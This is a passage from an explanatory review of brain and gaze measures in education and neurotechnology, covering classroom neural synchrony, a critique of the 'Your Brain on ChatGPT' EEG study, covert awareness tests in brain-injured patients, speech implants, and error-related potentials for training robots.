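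Other groups have found a link between brain similarity and learning. *Applying interpersonal neuroscience for understanding classroom learning in students with ADHD* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies with an average correlation of 0.44, though this includes similarity between teachers and students. Real classrooms are harder to study, but Poulsen, Kamronn and colleagues (2017) showed in *EEG in the classroom* that cheap portable equipment could measure ISC in a group of students watching a video together. *Learning with others* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded four students and their teacher simultaneously during science classes. EEG similarity predicted scores on an immediate test and on another a week later. But the samples are small, and the 16 studies in *Exploring Neural Evidence of Attention in Classroom Environments* (2025) recorded only 255 people in total, an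 average of 16 per study.

Results for gaze are less encouraging. *Using Synchronized Eye Movements to Predict Attention in Online Video Learning* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that gaze similarity predicted attention but not academic performance.

Bühler, Gerjets and colleagues (2024), in *On Task and in Sync*, reached the same conclusion in a more realistic setting. They recorded the gaze of 84 students watching an hour-long Zoom lecture on statistics. Fifteen times during the lecture, an on-screen question asked students what they had just been thinking about, and students reported following the lecture in only 36 percent of their answers. Gaze similarity was 0.21 to 0.38 standard deviations higher in the ten seconds before these answers than before the others, depending on the measure. A random attentive moment would therefore show more similarity than a random inattentive one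 only 56 to 61 percent of the time.

Even this may be optimistic, because Bühler and colleagues compared attentive students only with each other, and inattentive students only with each other. A teaching program would not know in advance which group to compare a student with.

Students who more often reported following the lecture scored higher on the final test, even after the researchers controlled for their pretest scores. Gaze similarity did not predict test scores. This result is not conclusive, because the analysis used only about a minute and a half of gaze data per student. The type of video probably matters too. The 2021 study used short, lively videos, which guide the eyes more strongly than slides do.

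The webcam result has also been hard to reproduce. *Can Eye Movement Synchronicity Predict Test Performance With Unreliably-Sampled Data* (Sauter, Hirzle and colleagues, 2022) found no clear relationship between gaze similarity and quiz scores. It used simpler calculations than the 2021 study and analysed only 25 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It is better evidence of practical problems. Only 27 of the 89 people who started provided complete data, and the webcams recorded an average of seven gaze positions a second, whereas the 2021 study had excluded anyone with fewer than 15.

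An experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), reported in *Using synchronized eye movements to assess attentional engagement*, gives further reason for doubt. Some students watched a version of a video designed to guide their gaze by example. Their eye movements were less similar to one another's, but their test scores were higher, so a school that chose videos by gaze similarity would have rejected the more effective version.

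*AI Matches Human Teachers*, a 2026 announcement by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes an evaluation of an AI tutor. Fifty-seven students watched a 14-minute lecture in an MRI scanner. Beforehand, some had talked for 8 to 10 minutes with a human instructor, some with an AI instructor based on GPT-4, and some with nobody. Both kinds of conversation led to more similar brain activity and better test results than no conversation. Gaze was less similar among students in the AI group than in the human-instructor group, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly. With about 19 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the human instructor may have been noticeably better.

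### From a class to one student and one point

Correlations across people are of limited use for judging an individual. Exam scores in the computer science course had a standard deviation of 17 points. Even if the correlation of 0.75 is accurate, knowing how similar a student's brain activity was to the class's would only reduce the typical error in predicting their exam score from 17 points to about 11. The prediction also wouldn't show which topics the student had misunderstood, because it would be for the whole exam.

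A relationship across people may not hold within one person. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, but most people make more mistakes when they speed up. Similarly, students whose brain activity is more like the rest of the class's may learn more overall, but one student's similarity may peak during an exciting animation that the student doesn't understand.

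The comparison among each student's own answers is therefore the most relevant part of the study by Meshulam and colleagues, because diligence, ability and background cannot explain why a student does better on one question than on another. The correlations in this analysis were much lower, at most 0.28, but several remained significant, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for answer length. If a student answered half of the questions well and half badly, a correlation of 0.28 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66, only a little better than the 0.61 that a text-only model achieved in predicting OneStop answers.

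Differences in difficulty between questions could also explain some of the link between similarity and scores. Suppose nearly everyone answers an easy question correctly and in much the same way, while each student goes wrong differently on a hard one. Every student will then have a higher score and greater similarity on the easy question, even if the scans contain no information about who understood what. The researchers tested significance by shuffling each student's scores among the questions, which does not rule this out. Subtracting the class average for each question from both measures would be a better test.

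The students were also speaking during these scans. Correct answers to the same question tend to contain similar words, so students who answered correctly may have had similar brain activity partly because they were saying similar things. In that case, a transcript would show as much about their understanding as the scan, and the teaching assistants had already used the transcripts to mark the answers.

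The comparison with experts was meant to show that the shared pattern reflects correct understanding. Students whose brain activity resembled the class's during the exam also tended to resemble the experts, with a correlation of 0.81 in the anterior cingulate. But the correlation was almost as high (0.74) in early auditory cortex, which processes basic features of sound, so clean recordings or similar speech may account for much of it.

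In a further analysis, the researchers measured how the brain pattern for each question related to the patterns for the other 15. Students scored higher on questions where these relationships resembled the class's, but resemblance to the experts' did not predict scores in any brain region. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few experts, or that experts think about the material too differently from beginners. They also note that a misunderstanding common to the class would become part of the class pattern. A student who shared it would then look more like the class than one who had understood the point.

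## EEG in the evaluation of AI writing assistants

In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint about people who wore EEG headsets while writing essays with and without a chatbot. It suggests that writing with ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think and remember less well later. Chow wrote in the *Time* article that brought the study to a wide audience that the research, whose youngest participants were 18, suggests AI tools could harm learning, especially in younger users.

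The preprint combines EEG recordings with interviews about the essays. Only the interviews tested what people remembered.

### Groups, sessions and essays

Fifty-four people from universities in the Boston area completed three sessions in three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web but not use AI, and the third wrote unaided. Participants stayed in the same group throughout. In each session, they had 20 minutes to write an essay on a general theme, such as loyalty or happiness, in response to a question from a US university admission test.

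Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, at the end of a four-month period. Nine former ChatGPT users switched to writing unaided, and nine people from the unaided group switched to using ChatGPT. All 18 wrote on topics they had chosen before. After each session, an interviewer asked participants, among other things, to quote a sentence from their essay and say how far the essay felt like their own.

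### How the team measured connectivity

The headset had 32 electrodes. The team measured connectivity with a statistic called dDTF, a form of the directed transfer function, which estimates how well activity at one electrode predicts what comes next at another. The calculation starts with a model in which the voltage at each electrode is a weighted sum of recent voltages at all 32, plus noise. Converting the weights from time to frequency gives *H*ᵢⱼ(*f*), the strength with which electrode *j* drives electrode *i* at frequency *f*. The usual formula is then

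dDTFᵢⱼ(*f*) = *C*ᵢⱼ(*f*) × |*H*ᵢⱼ(*f*)| ÷ √(sum of |*H*ᵢₖ|² over all electrodes *k* and all frequencies)

*C*ᵢⱼ(*f*) is the partial coherence, the relationship that remains between electrodes *i* and *j* after the model removes whatever the other 30 can explain. It is close to zero if the two electrodes are related only because both follow a third.

Because of the division, dDTF measures a share of the influence reaching an electrode, so a low value does not mean low brain activity. Time for Kids reported that ChatGPT users had the least brain activity, which dDTF does not measure. The word "drives" also refers only to a statistical relationship. Interference from eye movements or a tense jaw can create a false connection or hide a real one, because it reaches many electrodes at once.

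### The EEG results

Overall, the preprint reports that connectivity was strongest in the unaided group, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the alpha band (about 8 to 12 cycles a second), it reports 79 significant connections for the unaided group and 42 for the ChatGPT group. Posts on social media described this difference as a 47 percent collapse in brain connectivity.

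In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the most detailed published critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) explain that a "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in the other. So 79 connections were stronger in the unaided group and 42 were stronger in the ChatGPT group, but these counts don't give the absolute strength of either group's connections. In the beta band (roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second), more connections were stronger in the ChatGPT group.

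The number of tests is another problem. Thirty-two electrodes form 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs. Even if two groups did not differ, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would produce about 50 significant connections in each frequency band. *HERMES* (2013), which describes a software toolbox for measuring connectivity, warns that individual significant results can become almost irrelevant with this many tests. The 121 connections in the alpha band are well above 50, but many pairs share an electrode, so one noisy electrode can produce dozens of false connections.

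The preprint mentions up to 1,000 analyses of variance (tests of whether group averages differ) and a correction for multiple comparisons. Stanković and colleagues could not tell how the team chose those analyses or which results the correction covered. The preprint often omits test statistics and does not give the rate of false discoveries that the correction allowed.

They also calculate that the design would need about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About 100 people would be enough for the more usual 80 percent, but with 54 the chance is only about 50 percent. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

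The main evidence for a lasting debt comes from the fourth session, which had nine people in each group. Former ChatGPT users, now writing unaided, had weaker connectivity than the unaided group had shown in its third session. But this was their first unaided essay of the experiment, and the unaided group's connectivity had risen after its own first session, presumably with practice. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity was somewhat higher than the unaided group's in that first session. Their familiarity with the topic may explain this, but a lasting debt would be expected to make their connectivity lower.

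The people who switched to ChatGPT had higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in the first three sessions, so even in this experiment, using the tool does not reliably produce weak connectivity. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding people who write about a familiar topic with their usual tool, to separate the effect of switching from the effect of repetition.

### What participants could quote

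The behavioural result is much easier to interpret than the EEG result. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants knew the question was coming. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays.

A difference of 15 to 2 is too large to be an accident of a small sample. It can be explained without brain recordings, because people who paste in a paragraph have not composed its sentences and may barely have read them. For the same reason, people who report a weaker sense of ownership may just be describing accurately who wrote the text.

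The search group had lower connectivity than the unaided group, but the two groups did not differ in their ability to quote from their essays. This comparison is the best test of whether connectivity explains the memory result, and it suggests that it does not. Memory seems to have depended on whether people had written the sentences themselves, which the EEG results do not track.

Quoting is a narrow measure of learning, because a student may forget an essay's wording and still be able to defend its argument. Stanković and colleagues point out that the interviewers asked about participants' arguments, but that the preprint does not report the answers. They add that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to reproduce. The preprint is also inconsistent about the fourth session, with the former ChatGPT users scoring better at quoting in the results section but worse in the discussion.

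### From connectivity to learning

The EEG results support a claim about learning only if lower connectivity means less mental effort, less effort means less engagement, and less engagement means weaker learning.

The first assumption is problematic because the groups were doing different things. Unaided writers spent most of their 20 minutes composing and typing. A blog post, *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, notes that ChatGPT users would have typed less and spent more time using the mouse, reading and editing. Searching the web involves scanning, clicking and reading. These activities involve different movements and visual input, so the EEG should differ between groups even if everyone tried equally hard. Stanković and colleagues suggest shifts of attention, changes of strategy and lower motivation as other possible explanations. Reverse inference usually has this weakness,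 and averaging over a whole writing session makes it worse.

Engagement is broader than effort. The preprint defines it to include focused attention, emotional involvement and persistence, but barely covers the last two. Someone who lets ChatGPT handle the spelling and phrasing may put less effort into the essay overall and still care a good deal about the argument. The time limit may also have mattered, since participants complained of being rushed and people in a hurry will probably rely on a chatbot more than they would at home.

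The last assumption, that learning falls when engagement falls, is more plausible, because people generally learn more when they work on the material. But effort helps only if it is directed at the content. Copying out a chapter with the non-dominant hand is hard work and teaches very little about the chapter. The blogger Goedecke similarly notes of the EEG results that researchers don't really know which kinds of brain activity matter for learning. The experiment could not settle this, since the participants had no set material to learn and took no later test of knowledge.

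The evidence supports the modest conclusion that people remember little of the wording of an essay a chatbot largely wrote for them. That could well matter for education, since schools set essays partly to make students think through a subject. It is unknown whether the students in this experiment learned less about loyalty or happiness.

### The authors' own cautions

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" when asked whether chatbots make people "dumber". They ask journalists to avoid phrases such as "brain rot", "harm", "damage" and "terrifying findings". They say they released the work before peer review to get feedback quickly on a pressing subject, and that they expect studies with other tasks and populations to add to it. They also point to the limitations listed in the preprint. Stanković and colleagues note that these include not dividing writing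 into stages, a step that would have made the EEG easier to interpret.

The FAQ mainly addresses the press coverage, not the statistical objections, which Stanković and colleagues published the following year. Its requests had limited effect. In November 2025 The Irish Times covered the study under the headline *How AI and social media contribute to 'brain rot'*. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes a programming exercise that was never part of the experiment and reports that ChatGPT increased mental load, roughly the opposite of the preprint's conclusion.

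Kosmyna's public comments were sometimes stronger than the FAQ. Kosmyna told Time for Kids, "Developing brains are at the highest risk." This may be true, but the experiment cannot support it because it tested adults and did not measure brain development.

### Later studies of AI assistance

Later experiments have only partly reproduced the pattern. In the most careful of them, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), Burelli, Calefato and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. Sixty computing students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The main EEG measure was the ratio of theta power (4 to 8 cycles a second) to alpha power, a ratio that tends to rise with mental load.

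As predicted, this ratio was lower with ChatGPT, but only in the first task. In the second task, but not the first, students blinked more with ChatGPT, which Burelli and colleagues also interpret as a sign of lower engagement. Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not distinguish the two conditions.

Every student worked both with and without ChatGPT, so each should have served as their own comparison. But an effect confined to the first task rests on comparing different students, some with ChatGPT and some without. The screen layout could also explain the blinking. People often blink when they shift their gaze a long way, and students with ChatGPT had a chat window beside their code, while the others had a static web page there.

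*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (Russell, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 people using Microsoft Word with and without its Copilot assistant for reading comprehension, event planning, poetry and a personal reflection. fNIRS sensors on the forehead recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, and a wristband measured heart rate and skin conductance. Participants reported a lighter workload with Copilot on the reading questions and the poem, but neither the fNIRS nor the wristband detected any effect of Copilot. The fNIRS did show differences between the tasks, so it was sensitive to some changes in brain activity. However, only 14 people had usable recordings, and a sample of that size can reliably detect only a large effect within any one task.

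*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes*, by the high-school researchers Khurana and Liew (2026), compared ChatGPT as a tutor, a collaborator and a problem solver. The researchers' own ratings of the 48 students' behavior differed across ChatGPT's three roles, but the students' EEG did not differ significantly. The EEG result is weak evidence either way because the headband recorded from only two places on the forehead, where blinks interfere seriously with the signal.

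Some studies found the opposite. *Investigation of the effectiveness of applying ChatGPT in Dialogic Teaching Using Electroencephalography* (2024) found more theta activity in students talking with ChatGPT than in students talking with a teacher, with averages of 5.28 and 3.42 respectively at one frontal electrode. By Burelli and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest greater effort with ChatGPT. Khurana and Liew also cite research on design students in which using AI tools was associated with better creative work and higher EEG measures of concentration. The effect of using AI on EEG evidently depends on what people do with the tool and what they would otherwise be doing.

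Evidence that AI help impairs learning is more consistent in studies that test learning directly, without recording brain activity. Burelli and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help with unfamiliar programming tasks lowered later skill scores by 17 percent. The drop was largest among people who delegated the whole task to the AI. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions that tested retention.

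### What EEG could add to a delayed test

A delayed test is enough to show whether an assistant harms learning. Researchers would teach specific material, randomly assign students to write about it with or without the assistant, and test them without tools at least a week later. The test should ask students to apply the ideas to new cases as well as recall them. To be useful, EEG would have to add information that the test doesn't provide, such as showing when in the session learning failed or predicting which students will forget material they seem to know right after writing.

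To compare EEG between students who write with and without an AI assistant, researchers need recordings made while everyone is doing the same thing. After writing, for example, all the students could listen to the same recorded objection to their essay and think about a reply. Another useful control would be a group that retypes an essay written by ChatGPT. If these students showed strong connectivity but remembered little, the connectivity measure would be responding to typing. To test for a lasting effect of the tool, half of each group should switch conditions in the final session and half should not.

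The researchers would then choose one EEG measure in advance and fit a model such as

delayed score = *a* + *b*₁ × pretest + *b*₂ × tool + *b*₃ × activity + *b*₄ × EEG

Here "activity" is a record of typing, reading and pasting, and could include an immediate quiz. The important term is *b*₄, because a difference in EEG between the groups could arise entirely from the tool. EEG would be useful if including it improved predictions for held-out students. Earlier work on brain similarity during videos suggests this is possible, since EEG predicted quiz scores even after controlling for grades. If the correlation between EEG and the delayed score were 0.2 after controlling for the other variables, the experiment would need about 195 students for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, more than three times as many as Kosmyna and colleagues had.

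## Brain activity as a sign of intention in people who cannot speak or move

In the essay experiment, the groups were doing different things, so the EEG could not show why their brain activity differed. A recording is much easier to interpret if researchers tell a person what to imagine and when, then check whether brain activity matches the instructions. Neurologists use this method to look for awareness in patients who cannot respond in any other way.

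### The command-following test

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tried the method on a 23-year-old woman. She had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*. People in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. While she lay in an fMRI scanner, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis whenever she heard the word "tennis", and walking around her house whenever she heard "house". Each period of imagining lasted about 30 seconds and alternated with rest, which gave the slow blood-flow signal time to rise and fall.

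In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. Imagining a walk around the house activates other regions, including the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places. According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, the patient's activity in these regions was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

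This is still a reverse inference, but the design rules out many of the usual alternative explanations. The researchers know what they asked for and when, and head movement or a drifting signal is unlikely to make activity switch between two sets of brain regions at the right moments. One early objection, which *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* repeats, was that the words might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity continued until the patient heard the instruction to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade within seconds.

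The two imagery tasks became the standard test because, as *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* notes, they produced the most reliable activity in individual healthy volunteers. In a 2010 follow-up by Martin Monti and colleagues, 4 of 23 vegetative patients responded. One patient in that study also answered questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". The patient answered five of six questions about their family correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. Guessing would get all five right about 3 percent of the time.

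### Why a negative result says little

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults with severe brain injuries from six centres in Europe and the United States. Examiners used a standard bedside scale to see whether each patient followed spoken commands. The centres also gave each patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI, EEG or both.

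Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) followed them in the recordings. Doctors call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. The share was lower among patients in a coma or vegetative state, of whom 28 out of 140 (20 percent) responded, although *Can she hear me?* (2026) applies the figure of one in four to patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. The other 32 responders were among 101 patients who had already shown some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes.

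The remaining 112 patients could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, so a perfect test would have detected nearly all of them. The actual testing detected 43 (38 percent). Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons why it missed the others. The patient has to remember the instruction and keep concentrating for minutes, which is harder than moving a hand once. Patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour, and the centres set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms. Even some healthy volunteers failed when the centres first tried out their methods.

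Doctors and families learn very little from a negative result. Suppose the test detects 38 percent of patients who can follow commands and wrongly flags 5 percent of those who cannot. If a patient has a 50 percent chance of being able to follow commands before the test, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 88 percent after a positive result but lowers it only to about 39 percent after a negative one.

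The 5 percent in this example is an assumption. Nobody can measure the false-positive rate in these patients directly, because there is no independent way to establish that an unresponsive patient is unaware. False positives are a concern partly because fMRI and EEG results hardly agreed. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.02 to 0.04. Bodien and colleagues attribute this to changes in awareness between tests or to differences in what the two methods measure, but false positives would also lower agreement.

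Cases in *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* show that fMRI and EEG don't always agree. One patient, whom examiners had judged vegetative in 21 assessments over two years, responded on both. Another, who could follow some commands at the bedside, responded only on EEG.

The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients, so the overall 25 percent is a poor guide to how common the condition is elsewhere. Still, some independent evidence suggests that the responses are meaningful. *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* cites a study in which 16 of 104 unresponsive patients showed an EEG response to commands to open and close their hands. Those 16 had better long-term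 outcomes than the others, although patients with milder injuries may be more likely both to respond and to recover.

### A dispute over bedside EEG

Most patients cannot easily get to an fMRI scanner, so a bedside EEG test would be very useful. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 vegetative patients had followed commands in such a test. The researchers asked patients to imagine moving their right hand at each tone in some blocks of trials, and their toes in others. They then used a classifier to tell the two kinds of block apart, based on 30,000 numbers from each trial (25 electrodes, four frequency bands and 300 time points). Since none of the patients responded visibly, the only evidence of awareness was that the classifier was right more often than expected by chance.

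Cruse's team gave their data and software to Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who concluded in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013) that the original calculation of chance was wrong. It treated every trial as independent, but muscle tension and alertness change slowly, so trials close together in time resemble each other whatever the patient is imagining.

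In a web appendix to the reanalysis, the group uses coin flips to explain why this matters. A fair coin has about 1 chance in 25,000 of landing heads at least 70 times in 100 flips, but a 17 percent chance of landing heads at least 7 times in 10. Anyone who counted each of the ten flips ten times would treat 7 heads in 10 as 70 in 100, and so think the result was much less likely to be chance than it was.

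The original analysis had also tested the classifier on pairs of neighbouring hand and toe blocks. When Goldfine and colleagues used blocks further apart, accuracy fell to chance or below for two of the three patients. The third patient had too few blocks for a clear answer. They then randomly swapped the labels of whole blocks and counted how often the classifier did better with the false labels than with the true ones. After they corrected for the number of people tested, none of the patients had a significant result, while two of five healthy volunteers did. The three patients' EEG also lacked the drop in 7 to 30 hertz activity that normally accompanies imagined movement. Goldfine and colleagues considered fluctuating muscle activity a likely cause of the original positive results.

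The reanalysis removed the evidence that these patients were aware, but it could not show that they were unaware. The third patient had only four pairs of blocks, which allow just 35 ways of assigning the labels, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/35, or 0.029, which the patient reached. A standard correction for testing 16 patients requires about 0.003, which this patient could not have reached with any performance. But if all 16 patients were unaware, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of at least one reaching 0.029 by luck. The stricter method also missed a healthy volunteer whom the original method had detected.

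Cruse's team acknowledged typographical errors in the 2011 paper but defended its conclusions in a published reply. They had meanwhile tried a simpler task, described in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012). They asked a man repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years to try to move his left and right hands, with rests in between. They reported EEG evidence of attempted movement, using only four scalp electrodes.

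### Decoding attempted speech

Brain implants provide much clearer evidence of intention in people who are paralysed but known to be conscious. When someone with paralysis tries to speak, the motor cortex still produces the activity that would normally move the lips, tongue and larynx. Electrodes in the cortex can record this activity from close to the neurons, and the person can confirm whether the words decoded from it are right.

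*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 20 milliseconds, the system calculates two measures of nearby neurons' firing from each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these 512 numbers to estimate which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make, or whether he is silent. Language models then find the most probable sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

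When he tried to repeat sentences shown on a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2 percent of the words right. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words with it at an average of 56 a minute, compared with about 6 a minute using a head-controlled mouse.

Accuracy was lower in free conversation, where he rated each sentence himself. The system got 53 percent of his sentences completely right, he corrected another 13 percent, and he rated 26 percent as mostly correct. His sentences averaged almost 11 words. If errors were independent, 99.2 percent word accuracy would make about 92 percent of such sentences perfect, and roughly 94 percent word accuracy would produce the observed 53 percent. Part of the gap arises because most of the conversations took place before the best decoder was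 available. He had also switched from trying to speak aloud to silently mouthing the words, which was easier and faster for him but lowered accuracy.

The language model improves accuracy but makes mistakes harder for a listener to notice. One output that he marked as incorrect read "we were to understand or figure out in that moment". It is fluent English, so only he could tell it was not what he had tried to say.

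Other results from 2026 go beyond text. In September, Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted device, announced that its first user had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. That month, NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) described an implant that decodes attempted speech and upper-body gestures together and uses them to control an avatar.

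Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have also turned brain activity into a voice without producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports a delay of 10 milliseconds, short enough for users to hear themselves as they speak. A reanalysis of the recordings raised the share of intelligible words to 94 percent, though outside experts said this still needed testing in real time. A second participant, a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS, used the technique to sing a musical scale.

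### Inner speech and unintended decoding

Trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so a device that decoded imagined speech would be easier to use. But it might also pick up words the user did not want to share. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) investigated both possibilities in four people with implants.

The participants attempted to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in the motor cortex across all four tasks, but the activity was usually weaker when the person was not trying to speak. In one participant, a classifier identified 98 percent of attempted words and 73 percent of imagined ones, where guessing would identify 14 percent. In another, it identified 92 percent of the words the person heard and 80 percent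 of those the person tried to say. Detecting a word in the motor cortex is therefore not enough to show that someone means to say it.

The researchers found a separate component of brain activity, which they called the "motor-intent" dimension, that distinguished attempted from imagined speech. It was present even in a man who could move only his eyes.

In real-time tests, three participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, the error rate was 26 to 54 percent in the two people tested. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also identified imagined speech more often than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might occasionally reveal private words.

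Kunz and colleagues tested whether they could decode inner speech without telling the participant to use it. They asked one participant to memorise a sequence of three arrows and then reproduce it with a joystick. While she was remembering the sequence, they could decode each arrow's direction at above-chance rates. They could not when they showed her the same movements as a line drawing, which she could more easily remember as a picture. The signal was stronger when they told her to memorise the arrows in words than when they told her to use a visual strategy.

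In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen while a decoder limited to number words guessed a sequence of numbers, which tended to rise as the counting went on. But when participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. These implants can therefore pick up fragments of private inner speech, but nobody has used one to decode complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thought.

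The researchers tried two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat examples of inner speech as silence. On existing recordings, this stopped it from decoding inner speech without making it worse at decoding attempted speech, but they have not tested it in live use. For implants that decode inner speech, they kept the system locked until the user imagined saying a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had used the keyword 98.75 percent of the time, or 79 times in 80. Card and colleagues' participant communicated about 410 sentences on an average day of use. At the same error rate, someone who had to unlock the system before each of that many sentences would encounter about five errors a day.

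### What the successes depend on

The command-following test requires the patient to cooperate, since a patient who ignores the request to imagine playing tennis produces the same result as one who cannot hear it. Speech implants also rely on signals that people produce deliberately, unlike systems that use passive EEG as feedback for a robot. Users spend many hours helping to train the decoder, although the counting experiment suggests that a trained decoder can pick up some things they did not mean to communicate.

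In the command-following test, researchers look for one or two known patterns at known times. A speech decoder can produce any of 125,000 words, but it only has to recognise 39 sounds. The language model rules out most sequences of those sounds because they do not form plausible English.

Noise is less of a problem for implants than for EEG because the electrodes are next to the neurons. A bedside EEG test needs dozens of trials of each task, and even then Goldfine and colleagues could not reach a clear conclusion from four pairs of blocks. A speech implant can decode a word from a single attempt, but only after training on many of that person's sentences. Card and colleagues' system also kept adjusting itself during use because the signals slowly changed.

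None of these results shows that a speech decoder would work on a new person without such training. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes the need to collect data from each patient as a major barrier to wider use. This need is a smaller problem for a medical device that one person will use for years than it would be for a product meant to work on people it has no data from.

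The intentions that these methods detect are also what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls proximal intentions, to do something now, rather than distal intentions, to do something later. Speech implants detect attempts to act at that moment, and the gaze classifier that predicted sandwich orders worked only a second or two ahead. A person who plans to change jobs next year need not be preparing any movement today, so the motor cortex may contain no trace of the plan.

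Motives are harder still to infer. The motor cortex prepares the same mouth movements for a sincere promise as for a false one, so a speech implant would decode both equally well. A patient who imagines playing tennis on request shows that they can understand and follow an instruction, but not whether they would want doctors to continue life-sustaining treatment. To find out, doctors would have to ask, with a reliable way for the patient to answer and good evidence that the patient understood the question.

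## Brain responses to errors as a reward for robots

Some robotics researchers want to use a brain signal that takes no effort to produce, unlike the deliberate attempts to speak that a speech implant decodes. They record EEG while a person watches a robot, look for the brain's response to mistakes, and train the robot to avoid whatever provoked it. If this worked well, people could teach a robot just by watching it.

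### The error-related potential

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief EEG response that occurs when a person makes or notices an error. Researchers first described it in the early 1990s. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak over the front and middle of the scalp about 80 milliseconds after a person's own mistake. A larger positive wave follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds, further back. The response to a machine's error comes later. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) reports a dip at about 200 milliseconds, a peak at about 300 and a second dip at about 400. ErrPs probably originate in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monitor how well an action is going.

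A decoder needs accurate timing to find these waves in a single trial. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder used the average voltage at 27 electrodes in nine overlapping windows, each a tenth of a second long, so a small timing error would put the peaks in the wrong windows. They attached a light and a light sensor to their robot's head to record exactly when it began to turn.

Outside the laboratory, an error often has no single clear moment. If a robot arm drifts towards a glass for two seconds, one observer may notice at once and another only at the end. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, consider this a main obstacle to practical use. Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022) tried to detect error-related potentials continuously while a simulated robot sometimes pointed to a different action from the one it announced. The German research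 centre DFKI later held a public competition, *Intrinsic Error Evaluation during Human-Robot Interaction*, on detecting these responses without knowing when the error occurred.

### Surprise and disapproval

According to Alimardani and Hiraki, an ErrP arises when someone recognises a mismatch with what they expected. A robot that stops suddenly because a child has stepped in front of it does the right thing, but the surprise might still produce an ErrP. In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, researchers produced ErrPs by making a robot stop unexpectedly. A robot that knocks over the same cup every morning is annoying but no longer surprising, so its mistake may not produce an ErrP.

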